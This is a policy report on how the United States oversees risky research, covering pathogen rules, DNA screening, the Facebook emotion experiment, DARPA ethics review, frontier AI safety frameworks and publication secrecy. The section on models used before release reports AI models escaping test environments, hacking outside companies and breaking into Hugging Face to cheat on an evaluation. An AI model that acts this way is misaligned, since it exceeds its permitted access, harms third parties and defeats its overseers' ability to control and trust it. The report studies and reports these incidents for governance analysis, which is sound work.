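| Effect if the research is "dangerous" | Work must stop | Government urges the university to stop it | Government urges the company to adopt its own checks |
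| Main penalty | Loss of grants, up to five years' ineligibility | The same, for failing to identify or report it | Possible difficulty getting federal money later |

Disputes of the kind described in the middle column have already occurred. In 2022 Boston University scientists combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. University officials said the study fell outside the rules because it was not federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Under the policy that the July rules replaced, NIH encouraged universities to oversee privately funded work of this sort but did not require it, according to a summary by COGR, an association of research universities. The annual report is therefore a modest extension.

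NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, sets out a broader draft policy on ordinary laboratory safety. It would cover all laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. It would subject the foundation-funded experiment to a safety check but would still not apply to the company.

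The July policy acknowledges this gap in a footnote on its first page, which states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop dangerous gain-of-function research, and the funding of it, by "all U.S. entities". An interagency working group will explore how to manage the risks of privately funded research. For now, the company's experiment may face closer scrutiny from local authorities than from the federal government. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to many biotechnology firms, has required local permits for genetic engineering since the 1970s, and its ordinance applies to companies too.

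### Is the policy too broad?

Many scientists object that they cannot tell what the July policy forbids. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said its possible interpretations "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general.

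The wording gives them some grounds for concern. Microbiologists make bacteria resistant to drugs to learn how resistance arises, which matches the third outcome almost exactly. Government funding then depends on whether the result could cause "significant negative societal consequences", which is a matter of judgement. According to a footnote, the benefits of some research should be weighed against these consequences, but the ban has no exception for beneficial work. Applicants must also consider "epistemic" risks, a term the policy never defines. Most awkwardly, a researcher with a project in the "potential" category must submit a risk mitigation plan, yet under the policy's definitions such a plan may not be for carrying out "potential" research.

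The projects already on hold suggest how wide the effects could be. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 concern tuberculosis, which some critics consider a poor target because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also halted some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. These suspensions predate the July policy, however, and the new review body could release many of the projects.

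The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

Health officials reply that they do not intend to impede basic or applied research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's page on the policy, adds that scientists may still develop essential medical products and defences against bioterrorism, and that the new process will streamline oversight. But these assurances do not help a researcher who has to sign an attestation and faces a five-year ban for getting it wrong. The agencies' guidance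 could help if it works through examples, especially for drug resistance and vaccine research. Without them, cautious universities will probably tell their scientists to avoid any work close to what is prohibited, and the policy's broad wording will stop more work than the research ban requires.

### Designs on a computer and orders for DNA

The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if its purpose is to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once someone seeks money to make the agent in a laboratory. Officials will set up a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. They did not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

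There are practical reasons to limit review to laboratory work, since a design on a computer cannot infect anybody and the software behind it has many harmless uses. But others can copy a design, and the policy elsewhere counts an "information hazard" among the consequences that make research dangerous. Under this limit, a federally funded scientist could complete much of the intellectual work on a new pathogen without review. If a company does that work with an in-house AI model, the main restraint is its own safety policy.

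Someone with a design still needs DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialist manufacturers. The danger became obvious in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that companies began screening orders voluntarily in the following decade, using software that private groups had developed. A 2024 federal framework then required grant holders to buy from suppliers that screen.

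On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter one, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of genetic code, for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They must use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised. The penalties resemble those in the July policy, and the requirements take full effect in October 2027.

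This funding condition can affect people who receive no funding, because it works through DNA suppliers. In a 2024 podcast on Podchaser, the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby estimated that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal money. A manufacturer that wants to sell to them must become certified and may find it simplest to screen everyone, though it does not have to. A supplier with only private customers can ignore the scheme.

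Biosecurity researchers see other weaknesses, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but pointed out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different companies and join them. Gronvall noted that it applies only to new benchtop machines, so the many already in use could still be misused, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without synthesising DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for all its new work.

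Two bills would extend screening to the whole American market for synthetic DNA. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), in January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the sellers, so screening would no longer depend on how a buyer is funded. A second bill, H.R. 10197, followed in the House on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

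Several of the firms that S. 3741 would regulate support it. The Office of Senator Cotton lists the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's endorsers. They have a commercial reason to support it, since suppliers that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June in which the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also called for mandatory screening. The requirements they asked for would apply to DNA suppliers and not to AI developers.

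Even so, neither bill is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two and aim for a law early in the next Congress. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles, along with the risk that the industry will gain too much influence over its regulator. She also sees a possible benefit abroad, because foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

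### Experiments on people

In the United States, protections for research participants also depend on who funds the research. The Common Rule, a regulation shared by about 20 federal departments and agencies, covers research that they conduct or support. It generally requires advance approval from an ethics board and informed consent from participants, though the board can waive consent if the risk is minimal. Trials of new drugs and medical devices have to meet similar standards whoever pays for them, because a company needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to sell the product. A social media company can change what its users see without getting this kind of permission.

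In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, without telling them, to test whether emotions spread through its network. For one group it hid some friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another it hid some that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

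Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand than the control group, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts shifted in the opposite direction. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. The software counted individual words, so it would register "not happy" as positive. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that even tiny effects matter on a network with hundreds of millions of users.

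Many users were angry that nobody had asked their permission. The paper, "Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks," stated that they had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. *Forbes* then reported that the company had added "research" to the uses listed in that policy only in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

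Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock saw only the results. Cornell at first announced that the US Army Research Office had paid for part of the work. That funding could have made the study subject to the Common Rule and its requirement for ethics review, but Cornell later issued a correction saying the study had no outside funding.

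In July 2014 the journal published an "editorial expression of concern", a formal warning to readers that stops short of a retraction. Its editor, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but he was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer replied to critics of the study that an ethics board could properly have approved it, and waived some of the usual consent requirements, because the risk was so low. She may well be right about this experiment, but no board had the chance to assess the risk.

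The law has changed little since. Federal agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, and most of the changes took effect in 2019. The agencies dropped a proposal to cover all clinical trials at institutions with federal research funding, regardless of who paid for the trial, but it would not have applied to Facebook. In 2019 Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced a bill to make large online platforms get consent for behavioural experiments and set up review boards, but it did not pass. Federal rules likewise don't require an AI company to get an ethics board's approval before giving two groups of users chatbots that behave differently and comparing the effects on them.

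In October 2014 Facebook announced research guidelines, staff training and closer review of studies on sensitive subjects or particular groups of people. A panel of employees from its research, engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would carry out the reviews.

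## How agencies and companies review the risks of their own projects

In risky research, the organisation that wants the results often also judges whether the work is safe enough to do. After the row over its emotion experiment, Facebook had its own employees review later studies. DARPA hires an ethics adviser for a year at a time. Frontier AI companies write their own safety rules, test their own models and decide what to do about the results.

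### Ethics advice at DARPA

DARPA groups these questions under "ELSI", short for ethical, legal and societal implications. Some of its programme managers sought advice on them before the agency had a standard procedure. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root ran a programme called URSA, which aimed to build patrol drones for fighting in cities. A drone would approach an unknown person, give a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and record the response. A human would then judge whether the person was a threat.

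Root met ethics advisers before hiring any contractors, according to Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019). Paul Scharre, an adviser from the think tank Center for a New American Security, accepted drones that reported facts about a person but was less comfortable with drones that made judgements. Root's design left the final judgement to a human, though it is unclear whether he would have done this without the advice. DARPA's *Integrating ELSI* (2024) lists two more programmes with outside advisers: Safe Genes, which developed ways to control and reverse gene editing, and In the Moment, which studies when people should trust an algorithm with difficult decisions.

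In 2023 DARPA, which starts about 50 programmes a year, advertised a one-year pilot post for a scholar to do this work full-time (DARPA, *Visiting Scholar*). Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, took the job and explained it in the podcast *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024).

Crootof set up a procedure for every new programme. While a manager is still shaping the plan, the programme team meets Crootof or an outside specialist. They first discuss problems that will come up during the research, such as the rules on animal experiments. Then they assume the programme meets all its technical goals and ask who would use the result, who could be harmed, who would feel threatened and how an enemy might use it. The adviser then recommends steps such as consulting the privacy staff, changing the measures of success or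 setting up a working group of people the technology would affect. Managers can also ask for advice later, and some did so when their programmes were nearly finished.

Heilmeier's list leaves out these questions about misuse, and DARPA's staff now face them while the plan is still easy to change. But Crootof did not mention any power to stop a programme. The podcast's host, Kevin Frazier, asked whether advisers could question the decision to start one, such as a project on more efficient AI chips. She replied that the discussion covers the risks and benefits of doing the work compared with what others are already doing. An adviser can therefore argue against a programme, but has to persuade people who want it to go ahead. Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, described a more modest purpose at a public event in July 2024. She said the agency's programmes should give policymakers the information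 they need, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024).

Crootof's best evidence that the advice helps comes from an unnamed programme she had worked on earlier. DARPA planned to apply the advisers' suggestions on one track and not on another, then compare the two. The contractors thought every suggestion was good engineering and wanted to use them all, so DARPA gave up the comparison. The contractor that adopted the most suggestions was the only one to meet all its technical targets. This is encouraging, but a well-run team might be both more open to advice and more likely to succeed. The abandoned comparison would have helped to show whether the advice or the quality of the team explained the result. Contractors also have little reason to resist advice that improves their product, and Crootof gave no example of a programme that DARPA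 dropped on ethical grounds.

This light review follows expert advice. A National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering committee recommended in *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014) that ethics review of military research be "as lightweight as possible", partly because formal rules tend to turn into checklists. The committee also warned that ethical problems are very hard to predict at the start of a project. To show what happens when an agency neglects them, it cited DARPA's Policy Analysis Market, which was meant to forecast political events by letting people trade on them. Critics feared that traders could profit from terrorism, and public anger led the government to cancel the project, which an internal reviewer might have stopped earlier and more quietly.

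### Inside one frontier safety framework

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy stating which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a think tank on AI governance. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

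| Threshold | What AI systems could do | Anthropic's main plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on dangerous requests, vetting of exempt users, attempts to break the safeguards, security controls |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detection |
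| Sabotage by AI | Act with enough independence and access to make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Regular reports on the models' behaviour and on how staff monitor them |
| Automated research | Replace a company's research staff, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Security research, logs of all critical development work, checks on the models' behaviour, outside review |

Anthropic defines the last threshold most precisely. It is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI capabilities improve at double the rate expected without much help from AI, provided that automated research plausibly caused much of the change. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, their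 combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, so at double the rate it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18 times.

In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying tests in its policy, because its best tests changed too often, and instead required itself to argue that a model is well short of a threshold. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that gives test results, describes its safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it analyzes that model separately.

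The policy also does not firmly require particular safeguards at each threshold. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For instance, it recommends that a developer whose models can automate research be able to protect them from theft by powerful states, while its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security.

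Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it clearly leads and has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the research threshold. The second is when all its serious competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to neglect safety is probably greatest.

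### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the argument for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create.

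The chief executive and the officer decide whether a model passes, and they can also propose changes to the policy it is judged against. The board must approve any change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar structure. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designated made the decision. The framework also explicitly allowed the board to reverse that decision. Anthropic's directors presumably have the same power under ordinary company law, though the company's policy does not state it explicitly. Google's February 2025 framework had internal councils approve responses and named no single person as responsible. Like DARPA, the three companies gave no outsider a veto.

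### How the companies score

Two studies have tried to measure this kind of self-regulation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

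A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, so the field's immaturity does not fully explain the low marks. The gap between the median score and the score for the best available practice was widest on governance, at 20% versus 75%. Most companies scored nothing for having an executive dedicated to risk, and many frameworks left unclear who had the final say. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unfamiliar dangers, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI consisted mostly of research ideas.

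The study covers only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and her colleagues also had to use judgement when scoring vague wording. They did the study at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the ideal framework they scored the companies against. Their scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Most of the companies signed in 2023, and the commitments covered subjects such as testing models before release and sharing information about risks. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored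 highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, and they had never promised to publish the details. Others, such as Adobe, hardly fit a commitment written for companies that build the most advanced models. Apple had signed only in July 2024, five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour, since the companies might have done the same things anyway.

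OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% are therefore not comparable. A company can score well on promises it helped to shape and still fall far short of the requirements an airline or a nuclear plant has to meet.

### Three decisions in autumn 2026

Scores cannot show what a company will do when safety conflicts with its plans. On 30 September Google announced that for now it would release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only on a restricted basis and not to the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Few companies hold back their best product lightly, so the decision is some evidence that internal review can affect a launch. However, a restricted release mainly reduces the risk of misuse by customers and does much less to limit what the model might do inside Google.

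On 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on the performance of its current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy counts acceleration that the company either observes or expects.

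METR had already suggested that Anthropic was slow to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold that month, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the new definition, a steady or slowing rate of progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

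The announcement did not automatically stop anything. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". For such a model, Anthropic must have an outsider review its Risk Report if the public version leaves out important information. The promises to delay also cover highly capable models, but only in the two situations described above. The company based its announcement on future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model qualifies.

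Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had chosen to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model's behaviour more closely matches what people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause at any time, and Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard.

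The benefit of such a delay is hard to judge. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back, not how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. Anthropic continues smaller experiments during the delay, and its rivals have not agreed to wait. The extra weeks may still help if they lead to a model that is harder to steal or better behaved.

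The delay came soon after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The sale, on 19 November, raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The new shareholders may be less patient with a longer pause.

### Models in use before release

Review before release comes too late for some of the most serious risks. A company's staff can use a new AI model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor long before customers see it. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could escape its test environment or sabotage the company's research.

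Anthropic's policy covers part of the period before a model's release. Its Risk Reports must include an unreleased model if the company decides that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. They must also include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company decides between reports that a model poses such increased risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Employees may therefore have used the model for weeks before the public learns of the danger, and the 30 days start only when Anthropic recognises the risk.

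*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during other tests, which ran without the safety monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

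Testing an AI model without safeguards is useful because it shows what the model could do if someone removed them, but these safety tests were themselves hazardous experiments. In federally funded biology, the July 2026 policy requires a university panel to assess a potentially dangerous experiment before it begins. AI companies, however, built their frameworks largely around product releases, and nobody outside the company had to approve these tests.

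Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the models companies use internally had not necessarily had much safety testing. He added that the incidents suggested companies' published evaluations may not reflect the conditions in which they use their models. If he is right, a reassuring report on the public version of a model provides little information about the version employees use.

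As an experiment, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait gives staff time to look for problems, but the company can end the experiment at any time.

### The case for self-review, and the case against

Developers know their own systems best. They can examine a model during training, compare it with failed versions and question the people who built it, while an outsider may see only the finished product. They can also act quickly. The independent body that reviews risky biology in the United States has up to 90 days to respond, and an AI company may have replaced its model by then.

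Critics can accept these points and still object to leaving the final decision to the developer. An outsider with enough access can acquire much of the developer's expertise. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, an approach the 2026 White House Accord also encourages. The need for speed is a weaker defence when the developer sets its own deadlines, and Anthropic's delay showed that a leading company can wait six weeks if it chooses to.

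The main objection to self-review is the conflict of interest. The executives who approve an AI model are also responsible for the company's revenue and its position against competitors. The Institute for Progress, in *How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies* (2023), warned that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in protecting their models and to keep what they learn about safety from their rivals. DARPA's managers also want their programmes to succeed, but their conflict is milder because they do not have to sell the result.

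Amodei replies that competition can also reward caution. He writes that many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The evidence for this effect is his own account, though it may well happen, and it works best for practices that are easy to copy. Amodei does not think the effect is enough. He wants a law that requires testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and that blocks the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

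The other objection is that a company can rewrite its rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in less than three years. In a log of these changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 the company narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model it applied that standard to.

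Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some of them are sensible. The most disputed change is the February 2026 rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI considered it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it would not follow in practice. Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

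That defence has some merit, but every competing company can use it at the same time. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring its board and trust to approve such arguments. California's SB 53 adds an outside penalty by allowing fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks. This makes the commitments in a framework harder to ignore, but also gives companies a reason to make weaker ones.

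## Who decides whether results are published

In most federally funded university research in the United States, the researchers decide whether to publish their results. In a company, managers decide, and they may weigh danger to the public alongside patents, competitors and the firm's reputation. The government can overrule both groups, but it has few legal means of doing so, and most of them depend on public funding or a patent application.

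### What the government can keep secret

The main rule for universities is NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan signed in September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers federally funded *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It does not cover proprietary research or industrial development. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1985), the White House promised that the products of fundamental research would stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that thinks national security requires control has to classify the results, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the money.

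The directive followed years of argument. In 1976 a Defense Science Board report had urged tighter control over exports of technical know-how, and in the early 1980s officials pressed some scientific conferences to withdraw papers. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as a milestone that scientists had fought hard for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole. The directive permits further restrictions where a statute provides for them, so export control law could still restrict research.

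Research under a defence contract might not count as fundamental. The Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces a Defense Department memorandum on how the directive applies to contracts. Under the department's rules, basic research normally qualifies wherever it takes place, and applied research normally qualifies if a university does it on campus. Other contracts require *prepublication review*, a check by a funder, employer or security agency before researchers may release results. Under the department's standard clause, contractors need written approval to release even unclassified information about the work, and must request it at least ten business days ahead. DARPA decides project by project which rule applies, so a company leading a project may need permission to publish when a university working under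 it does not.

Classification limits information to people who have a security clearance and need it for their work. An executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they normally can't classify a discovery that a company made with its own money. The main exception is information about the design of nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret as soon as anyone works it out.

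U.S. export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, and they also treat showing it to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department exempts published information and fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers lose the exemption for fundamental research if they accept limits on publishing, which gives universities a strong reason to turn down contracts with review clauses. A company that keeps a method secret stays subject to the controls, but it can usually avoid them by publishing the method.

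The government can also stop inventors from disclosing their work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency believes disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it indefinitely, and about 6,000 have been in force in recent years. Some bind private inventors who never took public money. But only a patent application can trigger an order, so the process doesn't reach a company that relies on trade secrecy instead. Britain's patent office has a similar power.

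| | University grant for fundamental research | Defence contract for other research | Privately funded discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides on publication | The researchers | The funding agency | The owner |
| Prepublication review by government | No | Yes | Only if the owner agrees |
| Classification | Possible, ideally before the award | Possible | Generally not, except for nuclear weapons |
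| Export controls | Exempt if the researchers intend to publish | Apply to sensitive technology | Apply while the owner keeps it secret |
| Invention secrecy order | If someone seeks a patent | If someone seeks a patent | If someone seeks a patent |

Officials who cannot or will not classify a result can still ask journals to withhold details. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board recommended leaving out the methods, and American officials passed the request to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. The journals delayed publication until the board reviewed revised manuscripts in 2012 and changed its mind, then published both papers with their methods. The Dutch government had gone beyond a request and required Fouchier to obtain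 an export licence before he could send his final manuscript to *Science*.

### Why companies publish, and why they hold back

A company researcher normally needs the employer's approval to publish, and confidentiality agreements usually still apply after the researcher leaves. Lawyers look for ideas the firm should patent first, and managers look for anything that would help a competitor.

A patent owner must publicly describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and in return gets exclusive rights for about 20 years. A trade secret can last forever but gives no protection against a rival who finds the same thing independently. Secrecy suits AI training methods rather well because companies use them inside their own data centres, where a patent owner would struggle to detect copying.

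Companies also gain from publishing. It attracts scientists who want a reputation outside the firm, and it lets others improve on the work. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI then built its GPT models on it. Google patented the design, but the patent did not stop rivals from overtaking the company with products based on it.

Sometimes the reviewers are protecting the company's image. In 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics research, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She objected and lost her job, although Google described her departure as a resignation. Reuters then reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics". According to Reuters, the company had also asked researchers on at least three papers not to cast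 its technology in a negative light, which readers could not have told from the published papers.

Corporate science had long been shrinking in many industries, though AI was an exception for a while. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi (2018), in *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D*, found that publishing by company scientists declined across a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. Investors also came to value a firm's scientific work less, but valued its patents as much as before.

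### How AI research became less open

When OpenAI began in 2015, it promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

The first big test was GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It published a paper and released a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University had released their own copy in August, using an estimated $50,000 of computing.

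It is hard to say whether the delay did any good. The lack of misuse might mean that people had time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. Some researchers suspected the delay was a publicity stunt, but OpenAI had no commercial product to protect at the time and kept to its plan of releasing the model in stages.

When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, was unusually frank about the company's reasons. He told *The Verge* that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later.

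Google DeepMind, long one of the field's most open publishers of research, also tightened its rules. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. The newspaper also reported that the company had held back a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared seeming to attack a rival. Google DeepMind replied that it had changed its policies to preserve its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

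The change is difficult to measure because nobody counts the papers that managers stop. The best long-running figures cover what companies disclose about their main models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of 37 points out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, but only about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed both the criteria and the list of companies, which may explain part of the fall. Training data and computing power were among the areas where companies disclosed least. Counting papers would not reveal these gaps, because a company can publish many papers without explaining how it built its best product.

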